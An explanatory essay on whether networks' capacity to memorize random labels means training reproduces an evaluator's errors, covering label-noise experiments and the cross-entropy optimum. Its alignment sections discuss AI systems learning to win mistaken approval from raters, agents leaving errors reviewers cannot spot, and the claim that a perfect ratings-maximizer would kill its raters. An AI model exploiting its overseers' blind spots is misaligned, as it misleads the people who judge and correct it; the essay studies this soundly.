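# Does the ability to memorize random labels mean that training copies an evaluator's errors?

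## The argument and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. The output depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In supervised learning, engineers give the network many inputs together with the answers it should produce, and adjust the weights until its outputs come close to those answers. The answers come from a person, a program, or another model, all of which make mistakes.

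Whether a trained model learns its evaluator's mistakes is an open question in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. Experiments have shown that engineers can train networks to reproduce completely random answers, which seems directly relevant. Some people conclude that training makes a model match whatever its evaluator says, mistakes included. Others reply that networks learn the real pattern first and fit the mistakes only late, if at all.

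### A network and its grader

Suppose an amateur birdwatcher goes through 10,000 photographs, half of crows and half of ravens, and writes "crow" or "raven" under each. The word under a photograph is its label. The birdwatcher is the grader, meaning the person, model or program whose labels or scores engineers use in training. A label is wrong if it differs from the correct answer, which an ornithologist with the bird in hand could supply in this case.

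For each photograph the network assigns a probability to each of the two names. The loss is a number for how far that prediction lies from the label. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it simply as the difference between the two, and classifiers usually measure the difference as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{label} \mid \text{photograph})$$

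If a network gives "raven" a probability of 0.9 and "crow" a probability of 0.1, its loss is about 0.11 when the label is "raven" and about 2.30 when the label is "crow". The loss is calculated from the label, whether or not the label is correct. So if the birdwatcher labeled a photograph of a raven "crow", the loss on that photograph falls only when the network gives "crow" a higher probability.

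Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss over a batch of photographs, and by how much. These slopes together form the gradient, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes them. The computer then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w),$$

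where $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the average loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. It repeats this many times, often going over the same photographs again and again.

The photographs used in this procedure are the training set. A low loss on them could mean that the network has learned to tell crows from ravens, or only that it has learned these 10,000 photographs. To find out which, engineers test it on a separate set of photographs not used in training, called the test set. University of Toronto course notes use the word "overfitting" for an algorithm that does well on the training set but fails on the test set. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes the standard setting, which assumes that both sets are drawn independently from the same distribution, with the same mix of birds, distances and weather. The inputs a system receives in actual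 use may not come from that distribution.

It also matters who labels the test set. If the same birdwatcher labels it, a network that has learned the birdwatcher's habits, including the bad ones, will score higher than one that identifies the birds correctly.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the birdwatcher's finger slips on one photograph in twenty, producing about 500 wrong labels. These errors are random, meaning that nothing in a photograph helps predict whether its label is wrong. Theorists often work with such errors because they are easy to describe. For example, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) includes a model of random label flips in its analysis of training on people's preferences.

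Suppose a second birdwatcher never makes accidental slips but judges by apparent size, and so writes "crow" under all 500 photographs of ravens taken from far away. These errors are systematic because they recur on a recognizable kind of input, and anyone who knows the habit can predict them from the photograph alone.

Both birdwatchers are right 95% of the time, but their errors depend on the input in different ways. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the label on photograph $x$ is wrong. For the first birdwatcher, $e(x)$ is 0.05 for every photograph, while for the second it is 1 for distant ravens and 0 for everything else. A network can reproduce all 500 of the second birdwatcher's errors with one rule, that distant birds are crows. No such rule exists for the first birdwatcher's slips, so the network has to memorize them. Memorizing means fitting the label of a single example through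 features peculiar to it (an odd twig, a smudge on the lens) rather than through a pattern that other examples share.

### The inference, step by step

Set out in order, the argument from random labels runs like this:

1. Networks can fit arbitrary labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers to zero training error on labels assigned at random.
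2. Gradient descent lowers the loss on the labels that the grader supplied, and a wrong label enters that loss in the same way as a correct one.
3. Therefore training will make the network copy whatever the grader says.

Step 1 is about capacity, the range of input-to-label assignments that a network can represent and that training can reach. Step 2 follows from the formula for the loss. The conclusion is about what training *will* do, and reaching it from these steps requires several unstated premises.

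First, the argument depends on an ordinary training run going as far as the experiment did. Interpolation means training until the network gives every training example its assigned label, even when that label is wrong. The fact that a network can fit 500 wrong labels doesn't show when in training it would fit them. A run that stops short of interpolation may leave many wrong labels unfitted, and which ones it leaves depends on what the network learns early and what it learns late.

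The argument also assumes that a grader's errors behave like random labels. In the pure random-label experiment, the network has no correct pattern to learn, and the errors have no pattern either. Both birdwatchers, however, are right on 9,500 photographs, so the network can learn a correct pattern, and the second birdwatcher's errors also follow a pattern. One could argue that copying is less likely than the experiment suggests, because the network has something better to learn, or more likely, because patterned errors are easier to learn than noise.

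The argument also needs a step from the training set to new inputs. A network can give the grader's label on every training photograph without giving the label the grader would give on a new one. Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted random labels perfectly but did no better than chance on the test set, because there was no relation between inputs and labels for them to learn.

And finally the word "copy" has to keep one meaning from start to finish, which it generally doesn't.

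### What "copying" can mean

In the weakest sense, a network copies errors if it reproduces the wrong labels on its training examples. The network trained on the first birdwatcher's labels does this if it answers "crow" for each training photograph of a raven that the birdwatcher labeled "crow" by a slip of the finger. The random-label result demonstrates only this kind of copying. It is harmless for many purposes, because nobody needs the network to name those photographs again.

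People who worry about fallible graders usually mean a more consequential problem, that the network makes the same errors on new inputs. The network trained on the second birdwatcher's labels does this if it calls a distant raven a crow in a new photograph. It can do this without matching every wrong label in training, and a network that has memorized a few hundred slips may still name new birds correctly. There is evidence of this kind of copying from well-known image collections. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) reports that higher-capacity models reflect systematic label errors in their predictions more than smaller models do.

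Copying can also mean producing outputs because the grader mistakenly approves them. In this case, the grader scores what the network produces instead of labeling a fixed pile of photographs. Suppose the network chooses pictures for the crow page of a field guide, and the second birdwatcher accepts or rejects each one. Distant ravens win as much approval as crows, so if they are easier to find, training will shift the choices toward them. The grader's error rate was 5% on an ordinary pile of photographs, but it could be anything on the pictures the network ends up choosing. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns of this same problem if alignment research is handed to AI agents. When the agents are under pressure to satisfy reviewers, it argues, the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers are worst at spotting.

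### Item 20 of "AGI Ruin"

The argument matters because of an alignment claim in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. In item 20, Yudkowsky writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He argues that a system that faithfully learns the function expressed by human feedback therefore learns an inaccurate description of what humans prefer. The best predictor of human ratings also predicts the raters' errors, so it correctly predicts higher scores for outputs that cause the raters to err. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized those ratings would kill the raters.

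None of this depends on the random-label result. Yudkowsky presents the claim as a fact about the environment, not the optimizer: the errors have a pattern, so the most accurate account of the ratings contains that pattern, whatever kind of system does the learning. Random labels are close to the opposite case, since by construction they have no pattern. A network too small to memorize 500 slips could still learn to label distant birds as crows. So showing that networks resist random errors would not refute item 20, and showing that they can memorize anything would not establish it.

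Item 20 is also a conditional claim about what follows if a system learns and maximizes the ratings. It does not predict that training will produce such a system, and in item 16 Yudkowsky denies that training reliably does. He argues that training hard on an exact loss does not give the AI a goal of pursuing that loss in new circumstances. His example is human evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness but produced people who do not explicitly pursue it.

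Eli Tyre was puzzled by the item for a different reason, which he discussed with the alignment researcher John Wentworth in a written dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Tyre agreed that a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings, whose scores are then used to train another system) would inherit the raters' biases, but he did not see why a model that was slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. Wentworth answered that slight errors would be fine if they were slight everywhere, but that in many situations ratings are "spectacularly far off" from what people want. He considered the word "bias" misleading because it suggests that the data are roughly right everywhere.

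The distinction matters once a system searches for highly rated outputs. Let $v(x)$ be the true worth of an output $x$ and $r(x)$ its rating. If $|r(x) - v(x)| \le \varepsilon$ for every possible output, the top-rated output is worth at most $2\varepsilon$ less than the best one, because its own rating is at most $\varepsilon$ too high and the best output's rating is at most $\varepsilon$ too low. If instead the ratings are exact nearly everywhere but far too high in one small region, the average error rate can be the same, but the bound no longer holds and a search for the highest rating leads to that region.

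Wentworth's examples of bad ratings are mostly from everyday life. People's reports of how happy they are during an activity match poorly with what they predicted beforehand or remember afterwards. For example, waiting in line may take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of the memory of it. These examples make it plausible that ratings are a poor proxy for what people want, but they fall well short of showing that the errors are large enough to be lethal. One commenter on the dialogue also thought the "everywhere" condition was too strong, citing theorems, proved with Drake Thomas, showing that selecting hard for a flawed rating can still yield a lot of true value if extreme errors are rarer than extreme true values. The commenter conceded that the theorems assume the error is independent of the true value, which is a strong assumption for human ratings.

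Wentworth and Tyre then discussed whether training would produce a system that aims at the ratings at all, which Wentworth treats as a separate question from item 20. He expects that it would, because wherever high ratings and real human happiness differed during training, pursuing the ratings earned more reward. Tyre objected that a system has no clear model of the rating process early in training, so it might first learn simpler lessons, such as not hurting people, and keep them. By the end, Tyre was tentatively persuaded that very general systems would rely less on such early habits, but he remained wary of forecasts about such systems.

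### Two readings

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue by Zack M. Davis, presents the wider disagreement. Doomimir, the pessimist, argues that because raters will make mistakes, training favors a system that models the rating process over one that adopts the intended goal. Simplicia replies that networks trained on handwritten digits still perform well under massive label noise, and asks why biased ratings should reduce performance by more than a little. Both could be right, because his argument is about winning mistaken approval and her evidence is about labeling new inputs correctly.

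Taken literally, the argument is that training drives a network to match the grader's output, including its errors, because the loss contains no other target. With more capacity and longer training, the network should then match the grader more closely on both wrong and right labels.

On the structure-first reading, a network learns the true pattern first because many examples share it, and fits errors only after prolonged training. If training stops before then, a network trained by a mostly accurate grader could end up more accurate than the grader.

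## What the random-label experiments showed

The argument from random labels rests on experiments that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2016 to study why large networks do well on new data. They used two standard image collections. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

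The researchers trained each network on the true labels, then trained the same design from scratch on altered copies of the data. In one copy they replaced every label with a class drawn at random. In others, each label had a fixed probability of being replaced this way, ranging from 0 to 1 across the copies. Each random label stayed the same throughout training. They also tried altering the images instead of the labels, by applying one fixed shuffle of the pixels to all of them, by shuffling each image differently, or by substituting pure noise. They kept the training settings they had used for the true labels.

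The table gives the CIFAR10 results without regularization (techniques meant to discourage overfitting). Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. In the other two networks, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. All four reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Guessing would score 10% on the test set.

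| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks fitted the whole training set no matter what fraction of the labels was random, but test error rose steadily with that fraction towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. They also fitted the shuffled images and the noise, and the loss started falling sooner on noise than on real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images differ from each other more than two photographs of cats do, so it is easier to give them unrelated labels.

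On ImageNet, with each training image randomly assigned one of 1,000 labels, a larger Inception network learned to predict 95.20% of those labels correctly. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, where chance is 0.1%. Nobody had tuned the settings for the task, so 95.20% is probably not the highest training accuracy the network could reach.

Zhang and colleagues found that networks took longer to fit random labels than true ones, but only by a "small constant factor". With random labels, the loss hardly moved during the first passes through the data and then dropped quickly. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) report that for a convolutional network on CIFAR10, the number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy falls towards a limit as the training set grows. They estimate this limit at about 10 passes for true labels and 35 for random ones.

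### What regularization changed

Zhang and colleagues tested whether three common kinds of regularization, which is meant to discourage a network from fitting noise, would prevent it from memorizing random labels. Weight decay penalizes large weights, dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and data augmentation shows the network altered versions of each image, such as cropped or rotated ones.

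With weight decay at its usual strength, small Inception and the larger plain network still fitted 100% of the random CIFAR10 labels, and the smaller plain network fitted 99.21%. AlexNet failed to converge. Inception also fitted over 99% with data augmentation, but only after the researchers changed a decay setting and trained it for longer.

On ImageNet, weight decay lowered training accuracy from 95.20% to 87.81% on random labels and from 99.53% to 90.60% on the true labels. It made both sets of labels harder to fit, and there is no sign that it selectively resisted wrong labels. The drop was slightly larger on the true labels, but these are single configurations, so that difference means little.

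Regularization improved accuracy on new images. On ImageNet with true labels, test accuracy was 59.80% without it and 77.84% with all three kinds. But guessing would score only 0.1%, so the network generalized even without regularization, and regularization cannot be the main reason that networks generalize.

More specialized methods may limit memorization better. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) added an output to a network, trained that output to predict random labels, and used its success as a measure of how much the network could memorize. A penalty based on this measure reduced memorization, but it improved or worsened test performance depending on the dataset and training setup.

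### How many weights it takes to fit any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that fitting arbitrary labels does not take a very large network. For any $n$ distinct inputs, each described by $d$ numbers, there is a network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights that can produce any desired outputs on them. It has the form

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max\{\langle a, x\rangle - b_j,\; 0\}.$$

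Here $\langle a, x\rangle$ multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in an image by a weight and adds the results to give the image a single score. Each of the $n$ hidden units outputs zero until the score passes the unit's threshold $b_j$, then rises linearly with the score. The weight $w_j$ sets how much unit $j$ contributes to the network's output. The network therefore has $d$ weights in $a$, $n$ thresholds and $n$ output weights.

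To see why this is enough, choose $a$ so that no two images get the same score, and number the images in order of their scores, $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_n$. Put the threshold $b_1$ just below $s_1$, put $b_2$ between $s_1$ and $s_2$, and so on. On image 1 only unit 1 is active, so one can set $w_1$ to give whatever output image 1 needs. On image 2 units 1 and 2 are active. The contribution of unit 1 is already settled, so $w_2$ makes up the difference, and this doesn't disturb image 1, where unit 2 is still off. The procedure continues down the line. If $y_i$ is the desired output for image $i$, then

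$$w_i = \frac{y_i - \sum_{j<i} w_j\,(s_i - b_j)}{s_i - b_i}.$$

Each threshold lies strictly below its own image's score, so the denominator is never zero and a solution exists for every possible set of labels, including random ones.

For CIFAR10, whose images Zhang and colleagues cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colors, $2n + d$ comes to 102,352 weights. Even the smallest network in the table has more than eleven times as many. The theorem only proves that suitable weights exist. The evidence that gradient descent can find them comes from the experiments.

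A network design's memorization capacity is the number of weights and units it needs to fit any labeling of $N$ points. Most results on memorization capacity cover only networks without convolutional structure, but *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026) addresses convolutional networks. In practice, a network's size limits how many random labels it can memorize. Attri and Guth needed wider networks to memorize random labels as they added images, whereas networks of many widths could fit the true labels.

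Entirely random labels are also the hardest to fit. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes a linear classifier trained on labels that mostly follow a rule but are partly random. If all the labels are random, the classifier can fit at most about two examples per weight. As the random share shrinks towards zero, this limit grows without bound. So a model that cannot fit 10,000 random labels may still be able to fit 500 wrong labels mixed with 9,500 that follow a rule it can represent.

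### What a network learns from random labels

The network in the proof stores labels one by one and learns nothing about the images, but Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) that trained networks do learn something about them. They trained a convolutional network on 20,000 CIFAR10 images with random labels, and then trained it further on 25,000 different images with either true labels or new random ones. In both cases it learned the second set faster than a network starting from scratch. Training on random labels tends to enlarge the weights, which can speed up later learning by itself, but the network kept its advantage when the researchers scaled the weights back to their original size before the second stage.

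Maennel and colleagues attribute the speed-up to the filters in the first layer, which come to match the images. Small patches of natural images vary much more in some directions than in others (neighboring pixels tend to be similar, for example), and training on random labels makes the filters vary along the same principal directions. They proved this for inputs with a Gaussian distribution and confirmed it on real images. In a small network, they replaced the trained filters with new ones drawn at random with the same pattern of variation, which recovered almost all of the speed-up. The benefit therefore came from a statistical summary of the images, which doesn't depend on the labels.

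With other settings for the initial weights and the number of random classes, the same procedure slowed later training. The researchers traced this to units in the later layers that had become so specialized during the first stage that many of them stopped responding once the task changed. Widening the network reduced the problem. Training on random labels first lowered the final test accuracy on true labels, whether it sped up later training or slowed it.

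This shows that a network can fit wrong labels while also learning about the inputs. It is not evidence that networks resist wrong labels, since these networks fitted them too.

### The explanations it was aimed at

Zhang and colleagues were challenging a standard explanation of generalization, not studying fallible graders. According to that explanation, a model does well on new data because it belongs to a small class of functions. If a class is too limited to fit random labels, then a good fit to the training set is evidence of a real pattern.

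A formula makes this precise. Suppose a class contains $|\mathcal{H}|$ functions and the training set has $N$ examples. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the gap between training error and true error for every function in the class is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, derives. Take the 10,000 photographs of crows and ravens, with $\delta = 0.05$. A class of $2^{100}$ functions has a gap of at most about 6 percentage points, so a low training error would mean something. But a class that can produce every possible labeling of those photographs has at least $2^{10{,}000}$ functions, and then the formula allows a gap of 59 points. Tossing a coin is wrong only 50% of the time, so the guarantee is empty.

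More refined measures of class size have the same problem. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match random labels, which is almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues tested. Another approach, uniform stability, measures how much the result of training changes when one example is replaced. It doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random ones. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, sum up the finding by saying that we may learn "nothing at all" about performance on new data from training performance.

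Gradient descent can fit random labels, so the class of functions it can reach is not small. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, distinguish a network's nominal capacity, the range of functions its design allows, from its effective capacity, the range gradient descent can reach. They explain that the random-label result rules out using a small effective capacity to account for good generalization. They add that the classical theorems are still true, because they guarantee good generalization when the class is small but don't rule it out when the class is large.

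### From "can fit" to "tends to fit"

The true-label runs matter as much as the random-label runs for understanding what training will do, as opposed to what it can do. Small Inception had the same number of weights and the same training settings in both. Trained on random labels, it learned a function that was useless on new images. Trained on true labels, it learned one that classified 85.75% of new images correctly. Capacity was the same in both runs, so it can't explain which function the network learned.

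Solutions that fit the training images but fail on the test images were available in the true-label run as well. By the theorem, a network with 122,352 weights can fit all 60,000 images when the 50,000 training images have their true labels and the 10,000 test images have false ones. Such a network would have perfect training accuracy and get every test image wrong. Small Inception has many more weights and, despite its different design, can very probably represent functions nearly as bad, but training didn't produce one.

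*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports experiments with three types of network on true and random labels. The inner layers had low rank after training on true labels, meaning that they worked along relatively few independent directions, and much higher rank after training on random labels. Attri and Guth found that 20 networks trained on the same random labels disagreed with one another about new images, while networks trained on true labels mostly agreed.

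The pure random-label experiment could not have revealed a preference for errors over truth, because its labels contained no correct pattern. About one in ten labels was correct by chance, but nothing distinguished those labels from the rest. The runs with partly random labels did contain a correct pattern, but their main result comes from the end of training, when the network had fitted correct and wrong labels alike, so a preference would have to show in the order in which the network fitted them.

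The results imply that neither the architecture nor ordinary regularization is enough to stop a network from fitting wrong labels. An engineer who trains a large network for long enough on the first birdwatcher's photographs should expect it to fit the 500 slips, unless another measure prevents this, such as stopping early or removing suspect labels. This rules out a strong form of the structure-first reading, the claim that networks cannot fit labels that make no sense. The literal reading still needs much more evidence, because the results don't show how the network would label new photographs.

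### Simplicity as the tie-breaker

If many functions fit the training data perfectly and training reliably finds one that predicts well on new data, something must favor that function over the others. The usual proposal is that training favors simple functions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes this as a soft bias, which favors some solutions without ruling out any. It also shows that simple linear models can reproduce the puzzling behavior of fitting noisy labels perfectly and still predicting reasonably well.

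For linear models, the preference can be stated exactly. When there are more weights than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data, and gradient descent starting from zero ends at the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. Zhang and colleagues tried this kind of solution on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and got a test error of only 1.2% with no regularization. Processing the images first halved the error to 0.6%, but increased the size of the solution (the square root of the sum of squared weights) from about 220 to 390. Small weights therefore explain at most part of why these solutions work well on new data.

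Sterkenburg and colleagues think there is a gap in the appeal to simplicity. The classical theory had theorems linking the size of a *class* of functions to generalization. The newer accounts rely on the simplicity of a single function, which depends on the language used to describe it, because a function with a short description in one encoding can have a long one in another. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting this second kind of simplicity to good predictions. They argue that calling this appeal to simplicity Occam's razor makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar rule of method.

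A theorem in *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) narrows the gap a little. It concerns a learner that picks its weights uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the training data. No one could run such a learner, but only its architecture biases it toward simplicity. The theorem shows that it still generalizes if a much smaller network could account for the data, because the large network's weight settings that compute nearly the same function as the small one take up far more volume than those that fit the data but predict badly. If the small network has width $w$ and depth $d$, and the large one has width $W$ and depth $D$, the error on new inputs after training on $n$ examples is at most about $wdWD/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

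They extend the result to training sets with some corrupted labels, but the guarantee there is weak. The bound becomes roughly the network's width times the share of corrupted labels, so with 5% wrong labels it exceeds 1 once the network is more than 20 units wide. The theorem also still assumes that a small network explains the data, the kind of assumption that Sterkenburg and colleagues want people to state openly.

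A fallible grader adds a further difficulty, because a simple function can be wrong. A preference for simplicity counts against the first birdwatcher's slips, but it favors the second birdwatcher's rule about distant birds, which fits every label in the set.

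## Which errors the training loss rewards a network for learning

The loss also treats the two birdwatchers' errors differently. The difference shows in what a network would output if it had unlimited data and enough capacity, and if training reached the lowest possible loss.

### The output with the lowest loss

Take a single photograph $x$. Graders aren't always consistent, so let $q_k$ be the probability that the grader gives this photograph the label $k$. If the grader saw many indistinguishable photographs, $q_k$ would be the share that got the label $k$. The network gives label $k$ a probability $p_k$. Averaged over the labels that the grader might give, the loss is

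$$L(p) = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k,$$

which textbooks call the cross-entropy. Now compare any output $p$ with the output that simply equals the grader's probabilities $q$. Since $\ln z \le z - 1$ for every positive number $z$,

$$L(p) - L(q) = -\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} \;\ge\; -\sum_k q_k\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right) = 1 - \sum_k p_k \;\ge\; 0,$$

where the sums run over the labels that the grader sometimes gives. Equality holds only when $p_k = q_k$ for every label. So the loss is lowest when the network outputs the grader's own label probabilities. The correct label appears nowhere in the calculation, and the literal reading is right to that extent.

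The correct label matters only through its influence on the grader:

$$p(\text{given label} \mid x) = \sum_y p(\text{given label} \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x).$$

Here $y$ runs over the possible true labels, $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each one given what the photograph shows, and $p(\text{given label} \mid y, x)$ is the probability that the grader gives a particular label to that photograph when the true label is $y$. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that only 60% of photographs like it show ravens. The first birdwatcher, whose finger slips 5% of the time, labels it "raven" with probability $0.95 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.59$. The slips change the probabilities from 60:40 to 59:41, so "raven" is still more likely. If the bird is also far away, the second birdwatcher writes "crow" whichever bird it is. The lowest-loss output is then "crow" with probability 1, even if the photograph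 contains evidence that the bird is a raven.

That calculation assumes unlimited data. In an actual training set, most photographs appear once, with one label, so $q_k$ is 1 for that label and the lowest possible *training* loss comes from interpolating the labels, including the slips. A network that gives the correct name a probability of 0.95 on every clear photograph has an average loss of about 0.20 on the first birdwatcher's labels. Memorizing the 500 slips would reduce that to zero on the training set but would not lower the loss on new photographs. Learning that the second birdwatcher calls distant ravens "crows" lowers the loss on both the training set and new photographs.

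### Top-1 prediction and sampling

Classifiers usually output only the label with the highest probability, called the top-1 prediction. A network can also sample a label at random in proportion to its probabilities. Suppose there are ten classes, every image is clear enough to identify its correct class, and the network has reached the lowest possible loss.

First, suppose someone replaces 40% of the labels with classes drawn uniformly from all ten. The correct class then has probability $0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64$, and each of the others has 0.04. About 36% of the labels are wrong, but a network that has learned these probabilities is always right if it predicts the most likely class. If it samples from them instead, it errs 36% of the time, as often as the labels do. When a share $r$ of the labels is random, the correct class leads each of the others by $1 - r$, so the top-1 prediction stays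 correct unless $r$ reaches 100%.

Suppose the grader is always right except on a recognizable 5% of inputs, where it gives one particular wrong label 70% of the time. The grader errs on $0.05 \times 0.7 = 3.5\%$ of all inputs. The top-1 network gives the wrong label on every input in that group, so it errs on 5%, more than the grader does. If the grader gives the wrong label only 30% of the time in that group, it errs on 1.5% of all inputs and the top-1 network errs on none.

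| Grader's errors | Grader's error rate | Error rate when sampling | Top-1 error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of all labels replaced at random | 36% | 36% | 0% |
| One wrong label, 70% of the time, on 5% of inputs | 3.5% | 3.5% | 5% |
| One wrong label, 30% of the time, on 5% of inputs | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Nine wrong labels equally often, 70% of the time in total, on 5% of inputs | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0% |

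A network's top-1 prediction is roughly the label that the grader would give most often to similar inputs. If that label is wrong, the network learns to give it every time. Less common errors don't appear in its top-1 predictions. In the last row, the grader labels only 30% of the affected inputs correctly, but it gives each wrong label to fewer than 8% of them, so the network still predicts the correct label.

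Top-1 prediction can at most double the grader's error rate, because the top-1 label is wrong on an input only if the grader is wrong at least half the time on inputs like it. This bound holds only for the mix of inputs used in training. The error rate can exceed it if the network later receives mostly inputs from the affected group, or if something searches for them.

### What it is worth to predict an error

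The loss also shows how strongly training pushes a network toward learning a systematic error. Take the case with the 70% error rate, and suppose that the grader's wrong label for each class is always the same one. A network that identifies all ten classes but can't tell which inputs belong to the affected group does best by giving the correct label 0.965 and the usual wrong label 0.035 on every input. Its average loss is

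$$-(0.965 \ln 0.965 + 0.035 \ln 0.035) \approx 0.152.$$

A network that recognizes the group can give the correct label a probability of 1 outside it, at no loss, and use 0.7 and 0.3 inside it. Its average loss is

$$-0.05\,(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.031.$$

Learning when the grader errs therefore removes about 0.121, or 80%, of the remaining loss. In this example, a network that has already learned the classes can't lower its loss by learning anything else.

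Most of that saving comes from recognizing the group and dividing probability between the two labels. If the network split its probability evenly between them on affected inputs, its loss would be about 0.035. Moving from there to 0.7 and 0.3, which makes its top-1 answer wrong, lowers the loss by only another 0.004. A fairly weak influence from elsewhere in training might be enough to prevent that last step, although the loss itself doesn't provide one.

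With a 30% error rate, recognizing the group still lowers the loss by about 0.047, so the loss rewards the network for learning the grader's habit even though every top-1 answer is correct. Correct answers are therefore poor evidence that a network has ignored its grader's errors. The errors may be present in its probabilities, where they would affect anyone who samples from the network or uses the probabilities as scores.

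Random errors at a constant rate offer no such saving, because every group of inputs has the same error rate.

### Diluting correct labels with random ones

All of this describes an ideal limit, and experiments can test how closely actual networks approach it. The experiments most often cited on this point are in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), which added very large numbers of random labels to the image collections MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet. The networks are small by current standards, but classifiers still train on the same kind of loss.

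Zhang and colleagues replaced correct labels with random ones, so more noise also meant fewer correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues kept every correct label and added $\alpha$ noisy ones by repeating each image $\alpha$ times with randomly drawn labels. A random label is sometimes correct by chance, so with ten classes and $\alpha = 100$, about 11 of every 101 labels are correct. The test labels were clean.

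The table shows the highest noise level they tried on each collection. The two label-share columns are calculated from $\alpha$ and the number of classes. Residual networks are convolutional networks with shortcuts that skip layers. For ImageNet, a prediction counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five most probable labels.

| Collection | Network | Random labels per clean label | Correct labels | Each wrong label | Test accuracy |
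|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional, 4 layers | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR10 | Residual, 101 layers | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet | Residual, 18 layers | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (top five) |

In every row, the correct label is the most common one, although over 80% of the labels are wrong. On MNIST it leads by only one percentage point, yet even the simplest network tested, a perceptron with no hidden layers, reached 40% accuracy. On both MNIST and CIFAR10, larger architectures lost less accuracy to noise than smaller ones.

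Reusing images makes this a different test from Zhang and colleagues' experiment. If one picture of a 3 carries a dozen contradictory labels, no network can memorize them all. The best a network can do, even on the training set, is output the mix of labels. Rolnick and colleagues checked whether the reuse mattered by training a network on 2,500 clean MNIST labels and attaching the noisy labels to other MNIST images instead. The results were nearly identical, which suggests that the reuse mattered little. But this is one comparison on an easy dataset, and it doesn't show what would happen if engineers trained a large network until it had fitted every label.

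They also trained at several learning rates (the step size $\eta$) for each noise level and reported the best result. They appear to have chosen the best by accuracy on clean labels, which would have given the networks some help that an engineer with only a fallible grader would lack. The paper warns that people still need test sets vetted by experts.

### Biased noise

Real graders make some errors more often than others. Rolnick and colleagues also tested this kind of uneven error on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. In one version, the most common wrong label was the digit that networks most often confuse with the correct one. In another it was the digit they least often confuse with it, and in a third it was a digit chosen at random. To find which digits networks confuse, they repeatedly trained the network on a small part of MNIST and looked at its mistakes.

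A parameter $\delta$ controlled the strength of the bias. At $\delta = 0$ the noise was uniform, and at $\delta = 1$ the most common wrong label was as common as the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until $\delta$ came near 1, then dropped. Bias toward random digits hurt accuracy only slightly more than bias toward confusable ones.

This is the result we would expect if training worked like a vote among the labels. As long as the correct label is the most common, the distribution of the other labels hardly matters. But the experiment went no further than a tie between the correct label and a wrong one, so it did not train any network on data where a wrong label was more common.

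In another experiment, on CIFAR10, the researchers attached the random labels to different kinds of images. When the randomly labeled images came from CIFAR100, a similar collection with different categories, accuracy dropped about half as much as when they came from CIFAR10 itself. When they were white noise, accuracy did not drop at all. One reason is that the formula for the lowest loss sets the output separately for each input. Wrong labels on white noise don't change the mix of labels on photographs of ships, so a network that can tell the two apart can fit each separately. By the same reasoning, a network that can recognize the kinds of input a grader misjudges can learn the grader's errors on those inputs and stay accurate on all others.

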